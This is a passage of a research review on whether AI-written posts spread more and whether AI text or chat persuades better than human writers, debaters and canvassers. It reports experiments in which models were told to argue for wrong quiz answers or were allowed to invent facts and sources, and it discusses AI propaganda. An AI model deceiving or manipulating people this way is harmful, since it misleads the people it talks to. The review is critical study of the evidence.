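This result is mostly about synthetic pictures and videos, not text. Of the AI posts, 54% had an image, 33% had a video, and only 12.6%, or about 760, had no media attached. At least one of those linked to media elsewhere. A post with a fake photograph counted as AI-generated even if a person wrote the caption. The researchers adjusted for the type of media but gave no separate repost figure for AI posts without any.

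The method is also likely to miss AI-written text. Someone writing a note can point to a six-fingered hand in an AI-generated image, but a false paragraph by an LLM looks much like one by a person, so the comparison group probably includes some AI-written posts.

Gemma 3 also rated 77% of the AI posts and 62% of the others as low in believability, and about 6% of each as high. The paper describes the AI posts as "perceived as less believable", but these are a model's ratings, and the model was told that users had flagged every post as misleading. Human coders agreed with its believability ratings on 83% of the pairs they checked, the lowest agreement for any of its labels. If the ratings are roughly right, the pattern resembles the one in the survey by Bashardoust and colleagues, where less believable claims were not shared less. Entertainment may be part of the reason, since it was the topic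 of 19% of the AI posts and 10% of the others.

### Why spread doesn't isolate authorship

An LLM can increase the total spread of a site's articles without writing anything that readers are keener to share. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, found that a propaganda site with ties to Russia published 2.4 times as many articles a day after it began using AI. Suppose that an invented site makes the same switch, with these results:

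| | Written by people | Written by an LLM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Articles per day | 10 | 24 |
| Readers per article | 1,000 | 400 |
| Shares per article | 20 | 10 |
| Total shares per day | 200 | 240 |
| Shares per 100 readers | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Total sharing rises by a fifth and sharing per article halves, but each reader is more likely to share what they read. The total is relevant to concerns about the volume of propaganda, but the claim that people pass on AI-written text more depends on the last row, sharing per reader. That comparison is fair only if similar people read both sets of articles.

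The choice of measure also matters for the posts on X. In the published averages, AI posts had 1,621 reposts and 2.80 million views each, and the others had 1,387 reposts and 2.00 million views. AI posts therefore had more reposts each but fewer per view, which works out to 0.58 per thousand views compared with 0.69 for the others. After the researchers' adjustments, AI posts had 15.9% more reposts and 12.3% more views, so the rates per view were about equal. Reposts also create views, which makes it hard to separate a post's appeal from its exposure.

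The accounts behind the AI posts on X also had fewer followers on average, about 596,000 compared with 882,000 for the others, and were more than a year younger. Researchers can adjust for differences like these, but not for what they haven't measured, such as paid promotion or a network of accounts that repost one another.

Timing can mislead in the same way. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compared Community Notes written by an LLM with notes written by people. A higher proportion of the human notes (18%) reached "helpful" status, but this may not reflect a preference for human writing, because the LLM's notes tended to arrive later and so collected fewer ratings, and X's scoring system penalises notes with few ratings. The average helpfulness scores were similar, and fewer of the LLM's notes were rated unhelpful (1.1%, compared with 4.1% of the human notes).

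### Engagement with AI-written posts

Studies of text posts have to use detection software to guess whether AI wrote them. They also measure likes, votes and comments instead of shares, and their results conflict.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, compared 16,600 articles on the blogging site Medium, half of which their detector had classed as AI-written. The articles classed as AI-written averaged 69 likes, compared with 128 for the rest. Writers with few followers used AI more, which could have explained the gap, but the AI articles also did worse among writers with similar numbers of followers.

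On Reddit, the AI text did as well as human text or better. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) compared votes on long comments from 2022 to 2024 within the same community and month. Of 102 comparisons, 76 showed no consistent difference, 25 favoured the comments that a detector classed as machine-written and one favoured the human comments. However, seven of those 25 came from a forum for teenagers, in a period that began in April 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. The early comments that the detector picked out there were repetitive and lacked punctuation. La Cava and colleagues suspect that older text generators wrote them, but teenagers could also have written them.

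Both studies predate current models. The most recent evidence comes from LinkedIn. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) scored 995,629 posts from June 2025 to February 2026 on a scale from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). Among posts by the same author, a score 0.1 higher was associated with 1.5% more reactions and comments. The data did not include share counts.

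The direction of the result depends on the comparison. With no adjustments, posts with higher AI scores received slightly less engagement. Adjusting for followers and date made the association slightly positive, and comparing posts only with others by the same author made it stronger. It fell almost to zero when the researchers held ten features of the posts constant, mainly length and links. Authors' AI-assisted posts were longer and had fewer links, and both are associated with more engagement on LinkedIn.

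The detector also makes mistakes. It classified 6.6% of LinkedIn posts from before ChatGPT as AI-generated, compared with 23.2% of recent ones. If it misclassifies recent human posts at the same rate, up to about 23% of the recent posts it flags could be human-written. Random mistakes would make a real difference look smaller, but systematic ones could create a difference that isn't there, for instance if the detector tends to flag polished human posts and readers like polish.

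Whether to hold length constant depends on the question. If an LLM helps people write longer posts and readers respond to the extra detail, length is one of the ways AI increases engagement, and controlling for it hides a real effect. But people may turn to AI when they have more to say or care more about the post, such as when announcing a new job. Those posts would have been longer and more popular anyway. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't rule this out.

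## Opinion change after reading a single message

The most direct way to test the claim is to give some readers AI-written text and others human-written text, then measure whose opinions change more. This measures persuasion itself, whereas ratings of a vaccination message measure only how persuasive it seems. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus were about as persuasive as amateurs competing for a cash reward. GPT-4 beat professional political consultants in late 2023, but the consultants were all Democrats, and GPT-4 had a clear lead only on right-wing positions. In an experiment from June 2026, AI text was ahead by 1.4 points on a 100-point scale, but the human writers hadn't been asked to persuade anyone. These results suggest that AI text is closer to matching motivated amateurs than to surpassing them. They don't settle whether it beats text by a professional who believes the argument.

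### Amateurs competing for a reward

The smoking-ban experiment by Bai and colleagues, in which the LLM's messages had a negligible 0.26-point lead over the human ones, was the first of three preregistered experiments with 4,829 American participants in total. In each of the first two, an LLM wrote 50 messages and people from an online panel wrote another 50. The human writers had no special training, but the researchers accepted only those who already supported the policy and offered $100 for the most persuasive human message.

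The second experiment used GPT-3.5 and a more divisive policy, an assault weapons ban. Among its 2,016 participants, the LLM's messages raised support by 1.81 points compared with the control text, and the human messages raised it by 2.35. The estimated difference was 0.52 points in favor of the human messages, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.74 points in their favor to 0.70 points in the LLM's favor.

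The average of the two experiments, weighted by precision, puts the LLM about 0.3 points behind humans, with an interval from roughly 1.3 points behind to 0.7 ahead. This is decent evidence of parity, because it makes an AI lead of even one point unlikely. However, it covers only two old models and two policies, and the interval doesn't account for the possibility that a different 50 messages would have been more or less persuasive. In the third experiment, which covered four more policies, including a carbon tax, GPT-3.5's messages raised support by 3.15 points. That experiment had no human messages, so it shows only that the LLM could persuade people.

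The two kinds of message may have persuaded people in different ways. Readers thought the LLM's messages came from someone better informed, more logical and less angry, and that the human authors told more vivid stories. Very few readers suspected a machine. In the assault weapons experiment, 94% of those who read an LLM's message thought a human wrote it. Bai and colleagues found that readers' impressions of the messages and their authors correlated with opinion change, but they did not randomize those impressions, so the explanation is tentative.

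*Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (Durmus, Lovitt and colleagues, 2024), a study by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, also compared AI models with amateur writers. The researchers wrote 56 claims about subjects on which few people have settled views, such as the ethics of space exploration. For each claim, they asked three people and five Claude models to write a supporting argument of about 250 words, and they offered a bonus to the most persuasive human writer. The 3,832 participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading one argument.

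Within each size class, every new generation of Claude was more persuasive than the last. Claude 3 Opus, the most persuasive of them, averaged below the human writers, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is weaker evidence of parity than the two experiments by Bai and colleagues provide. Only three people rated each argument (about 500 ratings in total for the human arguments and 670 for Opus), and most people changed their opinion by one point or not at all, so a modest human lead could easily go undetected.

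Durmus and colleagues averaged each model's results over four prompts, one of which allowed the model to invent facts and sources. That prompt produced the most persuasive arguments overall. Someone willing to lie would use it every time, so the average understates how persuasive such a person could make Opus's arguments. The study may also understate how persuasive the human writers could be, because the researchers assigned claims at random and some writers may have been defending a view they didn't hold.

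### Political consultants

In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), eight consultants from US political firms wrote 18 messages of fewer than 200 words, three on each side of three questions: whether US elections are rigged, whether deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration, and whether vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics. GPT-4 wrote 18 messages at the consultants' average length of 187 words. It wrote another 36 while playing a partisan Democrat or Republican, so the researchers could test whether people are easier to persuade in the language of their own party.

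4,955 Americans took part in late 2023. Those outside the control group read one message on each question and then reported their views. The table shows how many more points GPT-4 moved readers than the consultants did. Negative numbers mean the consultants moved readers more.

| Position argued | GPT-4 without a role | GPT-4 as a partisan of the reader's party |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elections are rigged | +4.14 | +6.69 |
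| Deportations are a good solution | +3.39 | +4.88 |
| Vaccine mandates are not a good response | +6.27 | +5.94 |
| Elections are not rigged | +0.86 | −1.58 |
| Deportations are not a good solution | −0.07 | −1.13 |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response | +1.49 | +1.15 |

GPT-4's lead was large for the three right-leaning positions and close to zero for the three left-leaning ones, where no difference was significant. Having GPT-4 play a partisan made no significant difference overall. Readers correctly identified the party it was playing only 46% of the time, so the role-play may not have been very convincing.

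All eight consultants were Democrats, which is the obvious explanation for the split. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether the consultants had put less effort into the right-leaning messages, and found that these were about as long as the left-leaning ones. But length is a crude measure of effort, and a diligent Democrat may not know which argument for deportation a Republican would find compelling. An experiment with conservative consultants could test this explanation. Until then, the left-leaning messages are the fairer comparison, and GPT-4 and the consultants did about equally well on those.

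The consultants' messages may not have been their best work, even when they wrote for their own side. Campaigns often develop material in teams over weeks, and the researchers suspect that consultants rarely write messages of 8 to 12 sentences. Campaigns can also test drafts on voters and drop the ones that fail, but these consultants could not.

### Messages that had already worked

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared 720 messages from 24 models with ten human messages, one for each of ten US policies. The human messages had persuaded people in an earlier experiment. The study ran in spring 2024 with 25,982 American participants. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human messages, not even GPT-4-Turbo or Claude 3 Opus, the strongest commercial models in the study.

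The experiment mainly tested whether larger models persuade better, and found that they do, up to a point. The smallest models often wrote incoherent or off-topic text, and models with that problem persuaded almost nobody. Once a model could reliably write a clear message for its assigned side, extra size added little. Some models with 7 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) did about as well as GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which are probably more than 20 times larger. The best-fitting curve predicts that a model 100 times the assumed size of those two would gain only about 1.25 points.

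This result looks inconsistent with the steady improvement that Durmus and colleagues found across generations of Claude. Both results make sense if, in a 200-word message to a stranger, models improve quickly until they write as well as a competent person and then level off. I would not assume the same for other formats.

The prediction also applies only to models that had not been trained to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that, in conversation, further training by a developer could increase a model's persuasiveness more than making it larger did. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that newer models were also more persuasive than experts in conversation.

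The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that AI can match human experts at writing persuasive static text. The experiments with consultants and pre-tested messages are consistent with that. However, their human texts were only nine left-leaning messages from the consultants and ten from the earlier experiment, so a few better writers could change the result.

### Editing and choosing AI text

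People who use an LLM to persuade can rewrite the prompt, ask for several drafts and discard the bad ones. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this helps. The human-written texts were six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert propaganda campaigns from Iran or Russia. GPT-3 wrote three new articles on each topic, using a prompt that contained a sentence or two from the original and three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style.

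In December 2021, 8,221 Americans said whether they agreed with the articles' main points, such as the claim that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the US–Mexico border wall. Each person rated four claims without reading about them and two after reading an article.

| What people had read | Share who agreed |
| --- | --- |
| No article on the topic | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, all 18 articles | 43.5% |
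| GPT-3, minus two articles that missed the main point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 with edited prompts | 46.4% |
| GPT-3 with edited prompts, best of three on each topic | 52.7% |

Without human help, GPT-3 was slightly less persuasive than the propagandists. When the researchers discarded the two articles that failed to make the intended point, the gap shrank by about half, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Editing the prompts had a similar effect: the researchers corrected the English in the example articles and replaced the excerpt with a plain statement of the main point. Readers later rated their agreement with that statement, which may have given GPT-3 a small advantage.

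GPT-3 leads only in the 52.7% figure, which probably exaggerates what a propagandist could achieve with it. Goldstein and colleagues used the survey results to pick the best GPT-3 article on each topic, so some of the winners were partly lucky. If readers were spread evenly, each article had about 400, and luck alone would put the best of three equally good articles about two points above their average. GPT-3's 5.3-point lead over the originals could therefore be closer to 3 points. The comparison also included only one original article per topic, so the propagandists' work did not benefit from the same selection.

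Choosing messages by judgement seems to help less than choosing them by testing on readers. Across both policies in the experiments by Bai and colleagues, LLM messages that people picked from sets of five were 0.94 points more persuasive than unselected ones, with an interval from −0.01 to 1.88. The picked messages were 0.56 points more persuasive than the amateurs' messages, but this difference was not significant. A propagandist who wants the full benefit of choosing would probably have to test drafts on real readers, and could do the same with human-written drafts.

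### People explaining their own views

The June 2026 experiment is the last of five in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, by Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues. Its texts date from the summer of 2025, when British adults wrote paragraphs of at least 100 words giving their opinions on political propositions. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote a paragraph of 100 to 150 words from the same person's bullet points. Participants could edit the AI paragraphs but left 77% of them unchanged, so the "AI-assisted" text is mostly AI text. Each human paragraph has an AI counterpart expressing the same person's opinion, which makes the human and AI texts unusually well matched.

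The AI paragraphs moved the 7,996 readers 1.41 points further towards the position argued than the human paragraphs did, a statistically significant difference. The paper says this matches earlier work, citing Bai and colleagues and Goldstein and colleagues, among others. But Bai and colleagues found AI and human messages about equally persuasive, and in Goldstein and colleagues' study, GPT-3's articles were more persuasive than the propagandists' only when the researchers edited its prompts and picked its best articles.

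Röttger and colleagues also tested whether the AI advantage depended on how much the AI had changed readers' impressions of the writer, which they call distortion. Other readers had rated every paragraph on 20 scales, and the distortion score was the average gap in ratings between a person's own paragraph and the AI version. The experiment used the 200 pairs with the most distortion and the 200 with the least. The AI advantage was 2.87 points in the high-distortion pairs and indistinguishable from zero in the low-distortion pairs.

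The distortion score covers much more than misrepresentation of writers' opinions, so it doesn't establish that AI persuades by misrepresenting what they think. In the main study, AI made writers' opinions seem 4.5 points more extreme, but it made their paragraphs seem 23.4 points more informative. A pair could therefore score high simply because the AI version was a better paragraph.

Weak human writing may also explain part of the result. AI changed impressions most when the original was poor. Writers who had seemed unusually unconfident gained 18.3 points in apparent confidence, compared with 2.6 for those who had already seemed confident. The high-distortion pairs therefore probably include many of the weakest human paragraphs. The researchers also left out pairs in which the writer preferred their own paragraph to the AI's, which may have removed some of the best human writing. Because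 they used only the pairs with the most and least distortion, the 1.41-point average may not hold for a random sample of pairs.

An AI lead of 1.41 points is too large to be consistent with Bai and colleagues' results for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Better models could explain the difference, but the human writers also had a different task. Bai and colleagues asked supporters of a policy to persuade a stranger for a chance at $100, whereas Röttger and colleagues asked people to explain what they thought. Repeating the original task, including the prize, with the newer models and a new group of writers would show how much of the difference comes from the models.

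### Length and topic

In some of these comparisons, the AI's messages were longer. In the smoking-ban experiment, the LLM's messages averaged 189 words and the human ones 158. In the assault weapons experiment, the averages were 285 and 242. If longer messages persuade better, the LLMs would have done worse than the humans at equal length. The experiment with consultants avoided this problem by setting the consultants' average message length as GPT-4's target.

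*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) compared charity appeals by GPT-4.5 and by people, all limited to 280 characters, which left less room for differences in length. In two experiments with about 650 participants each, GPT-4.5's appeals raised slightly more money. The experiments did not measure opinions, but the result suggests that an AI advantage doesn't always depend on writing more.

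How far opinions move depends heavily on the topic. Goldstein and colleagues found that propaganda increased agreement by about 20 percentage points, whereas the messages on smoking and guns moved average support by 2 to 4 points. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the propaganda also made factual claims that many readers had probably never considered. A reader can accept that Saudi Arabia will help pay for a border wall without giving up an existing belief, which is much easier than changing sides on gun control.

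When a topic is unfamiliar, AI text can change opinions a lot without being more persuasive than human text. GPT-3's unedited articles raised agreement by 19 points, but the original propaganda raised it by 23. Claude 3 Opus was also no more persuasive than amateurs on questions that Durmus and colleagues chose because they expected people's views on them to be easy to change.

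## Opinion change in conversation with AI or human persuaders

The evidence that AI is more persuasive than people is stronger for conversation than for single messages. In the largest set of experiments, models from 2025 and 2026 changed opinions more than every group of people they competed against. But GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than untrained members of the public unless it received personal data about the person it was trying to persuade, and a GPT-4o chatbot did no better than government reading material about a vaccine. The human persuaders ranged from survey workers paid a flat fee to world champion debaters, which partly explains why the results differ.

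### Short debates between strangers

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate online for ten minutes with either GPT-4 or another participant. The debates ran between December 2023 and April 2024 and covered questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Software randomly assigned the sides, so many people defended a position they didn't hold. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate, and the researchers measured how far they moved towards their opponent's side. In some debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

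GPT-4 did best when it had this information. People who debated this personalised GPT-4 had 81.2% higher odds (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%) of ending up in closer agreement with their opponent than people who debated a human without the information. Salvi and colleagues also express this result as personalised GPT-4 being more persuasive than human opponents 64.4% of the time, excluding cases where the two were equally persuasive.

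The 64.4% figure compares two people who started with the same opinion, one who debated personalised GPT-4 and one who debated a human. If their ratings differ afterwards, there is a 64.4% chance that the one who debated GPT-4 agrees more with their opponent. Ties are likely to be common on a five-point scale. If 40% of such pairs tied, the person who debated GPT-4 would agree more in about 39% of all pairs, and the person who debated a human would in about 21%. The figure appears to be converted from the odds, not counted from debates, because 1.812 ÷ 2.812 is 0.644. Converting the confidence interval in the same way gives a range from 56% to 72%.

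The 64.4% is not the share of GPT-4's opponents who changed their minds, and it doesn't measure how far anyone's opinion moved. A simpler analysis in the same paper put the advantage of personalised GPT-4 at 0.36 points on the five-point scale, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.60. Part of this advantage came from participants in the other conditions tending to move toward the side they had argued themselves, perhaps because making a case for a position can make it seem more convincing.

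Without personal data, GPT-4's advantage in odds over human debaters was 21.9%, with an interval from −16.2% to 77.3%, so it could have been more persuasive than people, about as persuasive or slightly less. The experiment also doesn't establish that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive. Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) changed the *p*-value for the direct comparison between the two versions from 0.04 to 0.07, which is no longer significant. Human debaters who received the same data did no better than those who didn't, but they had only a few minutes to read it and decide how to use it.

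The human competition was not strong. Participants earned a flat fee of about $3, took part in one debate and often had to argue against their own views. Insincerity doesn't seem to explain the result, because personalised GPT-4 kept its advantage over opponents who agreed with the side they were arguing. The estimate for that subgroup is very imprecise, though, with an interval from 6.2% to 367.3%. GPT-4 also had a handicap, because its instructions limited it to one or two sentences at each stage, so its human opponents wrote more.

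About three-quarters of the people who debated GPT-4 recognised it as an AI. If people argue back less when they think they are talking to a chatbot, as Tomaino found, some of GPT-4's advantage could come from their belief that it was an AI. Adjusting for participants' beliefs about their opponent reduced the advantage in odds only from 81.2% to 70.2%. But Salvi and colleagues didn't randomise those beliefs, and some participants may have guessed "AI" because the arguments were good.

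### Persuaders with a bonus at stake

Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, gave human persuaders an incentive to try harder. Their first study, in February 2025, had 1,242 American participants. Quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions while chatting with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant. For each question, the persuader had instructions to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one. Some questions were ordinary trivia, some included an invented option, such as a country called New Tasmania, and some asked for forecasts, such as whether Tesla's share price would be higher in two weeks.

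The 50 most persuasive people, about one in seven, won £10, twice the fee for taking part. The most accurate quiz takers could also win £10, so following bad advice could cost them money.

Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a person. These figures include answers that people would have chosen anyway, so a better baseline is the control group, which took the quiz alone and got 70.2% of the questions right. When the persuader argued for the right answer, accuracy rose to 82.4% with Claude and 78.0% with a person. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 55.1% with Claude and 62.4% with a person. Claude's lead over human persuaders was larger for misleading people (7.3 points) than for helping them (4.4 points).

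Claude's lead in promoting right answers is also less robust. Quiz takers followed good advice from Claude 88.6% of the time, compared with 85.1% for good advice from human persuaders. When the researchers left out 12 questions that more than 90% of the control group had answered correctly, the difference shrank to 2.7 points and was no longer significant. This is surprising, because removing questions with almost no room for improvement should make a real advantage easier to see. The lead was significant in a more detailed model of the remaining questions, so its significance depends on the analysis used.

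Claude's lead also shrank by about a point per question, from about 13 points on the first question to roughly 4 by the tenth. The human persuaders' success rate hardly changed, while Claude's fell mainly when it argued for wrong answers. Quiz takers who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed its advice less often afterwards (60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%). The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. The quiz takers had probably learned that Claude was unreliable. Most chatbots mislead people much less often than Claude did in this quiz, so their users would have fewer chances to learn the same thing.

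A second study tested DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. It had no human persuaders, so Schoenegger and colleagues compared DeepSeek with the human persuaders in the first study, using only the types of question that appeared in both. Quiz takers followed DeepSeek 62.6% of the time and the human persuaders 59.3% of the time, which was not a significant difference. DeepSeek was significantly ahead only when arguing for wrong answers (34.7% compared with 28.2%). Even that lead is weak evidence, because the researchers didn't randomly assign quiz takers to the two studies, and the groups may have differed in other ways.

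The prize may not have motivated the human persuaders to try hard. They wrote an average of 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. One of them, who had to convince a quiz taker that Darwin did not sail on the *Beagle*, claimed that the ship was the *Terrier*, named after the boat builder's favourite breed of dog. A bigger prize or more time might have led to more convincing lies. The questions were also about facts few people care about, and people give up a guess about Darwin's ship more easily than an opinion on immigration.

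### Tournament winners, debaters and canvassers

The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues used much stronger human persuaders, and three of the four experiments measured political opinions. Each persuadee first rated a position on one of ten UK policy issues. Software then randomly matched them with either an AI or a person who was logged in and waiting. The two took turns writing messages for two to ten exchanges, and nobody told the persuadees whether their partner was human.

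The first group of human persuaders was 132 people from Prolific, chosen to be representative of the UK. To find talented amateurs, the researchers ran a four-round tournament in which 1,154 people held 9,475 conversations with a separate pool of persuadees. They invited roughly the best tenth to compete against the AI, and 87 took part. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The 19 professional canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations with the public in their careers.

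The table gives the results in points on a 100-point scale, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Each group's effect is relative to the control group, which had a neutral chat with ChatGPT.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random laypeople | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
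| Professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The AI's lead over every group is statistically significant. In the first two experiments, the AI also led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Among people who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

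After the first experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions meant to close the gap, using a tool built around the AI that had outperformed them. They could chat with it, read its instructions and see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's opinion. They could also pick any point in a past conversation and see what the AI would have written there. In the next experiment, their messages were 19% longer and they made about 50% more factual claims. Their effect on opinion rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have helped.

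When the researchers estimated the AI's effect separately for each experiment, its lead over the debaters was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after. The debaters' improvement accounts for only about half of that drop. The rest seems to come from the AI doing slightly worse in the second experiment. The 4.6-point lead in the table comes from a different analysis, so it isn't directly comparable to the 4.1.

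No individual's estimated effect exceeded the AI's average: the highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, while the AI averaged 13.9 across the first two experiments. But the average number of conversations per person ranged from about 8 for the random laypeople to 25 for the coached debaters, which is too few to measure one person's ability well. The researchers therefore pulled each person's estimate towards their group's average, which makes outstanding individuals harder to spot. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than the AI's average. If everyone had been exactly as persuasive as the AI, chance would have produced about 16. It therefore looks unlikely that many of these people could match the AI, but one or two might.

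### Which side the rules favoured

Several of the rules helped the AI. Every conversation was in text, although debaters and canvassers mostly practise speaking. The human persuaders couldn't paste anything, and they couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues banned pasting to keep AI-written text out of human messages, but the ban probably hurt the best-prepared people most. The debaters had to retype their research in every conversation, whereas a real campaigner could paste answers from a prepared file.

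Whether this was unfair depends on what the comparison is for. A campaign manager deciding whether to hire people or use AI should count a chatbot's speed as well as its arguments, because the campaign would get both. Someone asking whether AI makes better arguments should try to remove the difference in speed. An AI limited to roughly the debaters' speed and message length did no better than the coached debaters.

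The AI also had better information about what works, because its instructions were to persuade by supplying information. The debaters could read those instructions only once the coaching began. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values, or questions and listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. A more personal approach therefore doesn't seem to have made up for people having less to say, at least in text.

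The human persuaders were all strangers to the people they tried to persuade, and a friend or a doctor might have done better. Meeting in person might also help, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text.

On the other hand, the human persuaders had far more help and larger financial incentives than those in the quiz, where the prize was £10. The debaters voted on which policy positions everyone would argue, choosing those they thought they could argue best. They had three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research and around five practice conversations. The four most persuasive debaters won between £250 and £1,000, and debaters earned an average bonus of about £8.50 per conversation, based on how they did relative to the AI.

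The canvassers earned £140 an hour and could win the same top prizes, but they had less help, with only a week's notice, no paid research and no practice on the platform. This may be why they did no better than the tournament winners, despite their experience. Their result is good evidence that an AI can persuade a stranger better than canvassers can in a text chat, but weak evidence that it could do so on a doorstep.

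### A chatbot against official vaccine material

A health agency considering a chatbot needs to know whether it would do better than the agency's existing web pages and leaflets. *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada. Their children had not been vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), a cause of cervical and other cancers, or the parents weren't sure whether they had. For at least three minutes, one group read material from their own country's health authorities and two groups chatted with GPT-4o. A fourth group received nothing. One version of the chatbot wrote in its usual style and the other kept to three sentences per message. Both were given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating, so they could respond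 to it directly.

Before the experiment, parents put their likelihood of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100 on average. Compared with no message, the government material increased this by 0.53 standard deviations (interval 0.36 to 0.70), the usual chatbot by 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65), and the brief one by 0.33 (0.17 to 0.49). Sehgal and colleagues divided the differences by the spread that remained after accounting for parents' earlier answers, which makes the effects look larger.

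Both chatbots persuaded parents, but neither did better than the reading material. The difference between 0.48 and 0.53 immediately afterwards is too small to show that the material was better than the usual chatbot. By 45 days, only the material still had a detectable effect on intentions. About 19% of parents in the chatbot groups did not answer the main question after the intervention, compared with 13% of those assigned the material. The parents who dropped out were slightly more hesitant about vaccines, so their absence probably didn't make the chatbots look worse than they were.

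Other trials of chatbots for HPV vaccination have had more positive results, but Sehgal and colleagues point out that the comparisons in those trials favored the chatbots. In one American trial, a GPT-4 chatbot increased parents' intentions to vaccinate more than a CDC brochure did, but parents spent much longer with the chatbot. In a Chinese trial, parents with two weeks' access to a chatbot were much more likely to book or obtain the vaccine than parents who received no intervention. Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the three-country trial's senior author, says in Annenberg School for Communication's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools* that "comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test".

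This trial compared GPT-4o with human-written government material rather than with a human persuader, so it doesn't contradict the results for debaters and canvassers. GPT-4o might have persuaded more parents than a nurse would have on the same chat service, even if it did no better than a good leaflet.

### How far the comparator explains the disagreement

The first experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues offers the cleanest evidence on this question, because random laypeople, tournament winners and debaters all argued about the same issues under the same rules. The debaters moved opinion 3.6 points further than the random laypeople did. A hypothetical older model that moved opinion by 6 points in the same setting would beat the random laypeople by 1.3 points and lose to the debaters by 2.3. Two research teams could test that model, one against the laypeople and the other against the debaters,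 and reach opposite conclusions about whether AI is more persuasive than people.

These differences between groups don't measure talent alone. The tournament winners moved opinion 2.5 points further than the random laypeople, but they also earned twice as much per hour, had about 13 practice conversations and received a bonus for each conversation based on how persuasive they were. Some of the random laypeople might have done as well with the same money and practice. A study that pays survey workers a flat fee for a single attempt therefore probably underestimates how persuasive ordinary people can be.

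The strength of the human persuaders can't explain all the differences between studies, though, because newer models beat champion debaters while GPT-4 without personal data had no clear lead over strangers paid a flat fee. Better models are one likely reason. Another is that GPT-4 could write only a sentence or two at a time, whereas the newer models averaged almost 300 words per message. GPT-4 may also have had a real lead that Salvi and colleagues' study was too small to detect, since it had only 150 debates in that condition, compared with about 1,000 conversations for each human group in the later experiments.

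## Whether the advantage lies in the writing or in the amount of information

The models that beat champion debaters wrote more than five times as many words per reply as the debaters did, so they may have won by writing more rather than better. An AI held to the debaters' length and speed did no better than they did, which suggests that the advantage over skilled opponents came from quantity. It is less clear whether the extra text was persuasive because of the facts in it, its length, or the speed at which it arrived.

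### What makes one AI more persuasive than another

Much of the case that the advantage lies in the amount of information comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025. Its researchers, six of whom later worked on the debater experiments, had 19 models argue for 707 political positions in conversations with UK adults. They report 76,977 participants, but some people took part more than once, so the number of different people was 42,357.

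The study compared AI with AI, or AI with no persuasive conversation, so it can help explain why some models and instructions work better than others. Because it had no human persuaders, it can't show that AI is more persuasive than people. The table gives the main results in points on a 100-point scale.

| Change | Effect before the change | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 8.34 | 2.29 |
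| Picking the best of several replies, open models | 7.3 | 2.32 |
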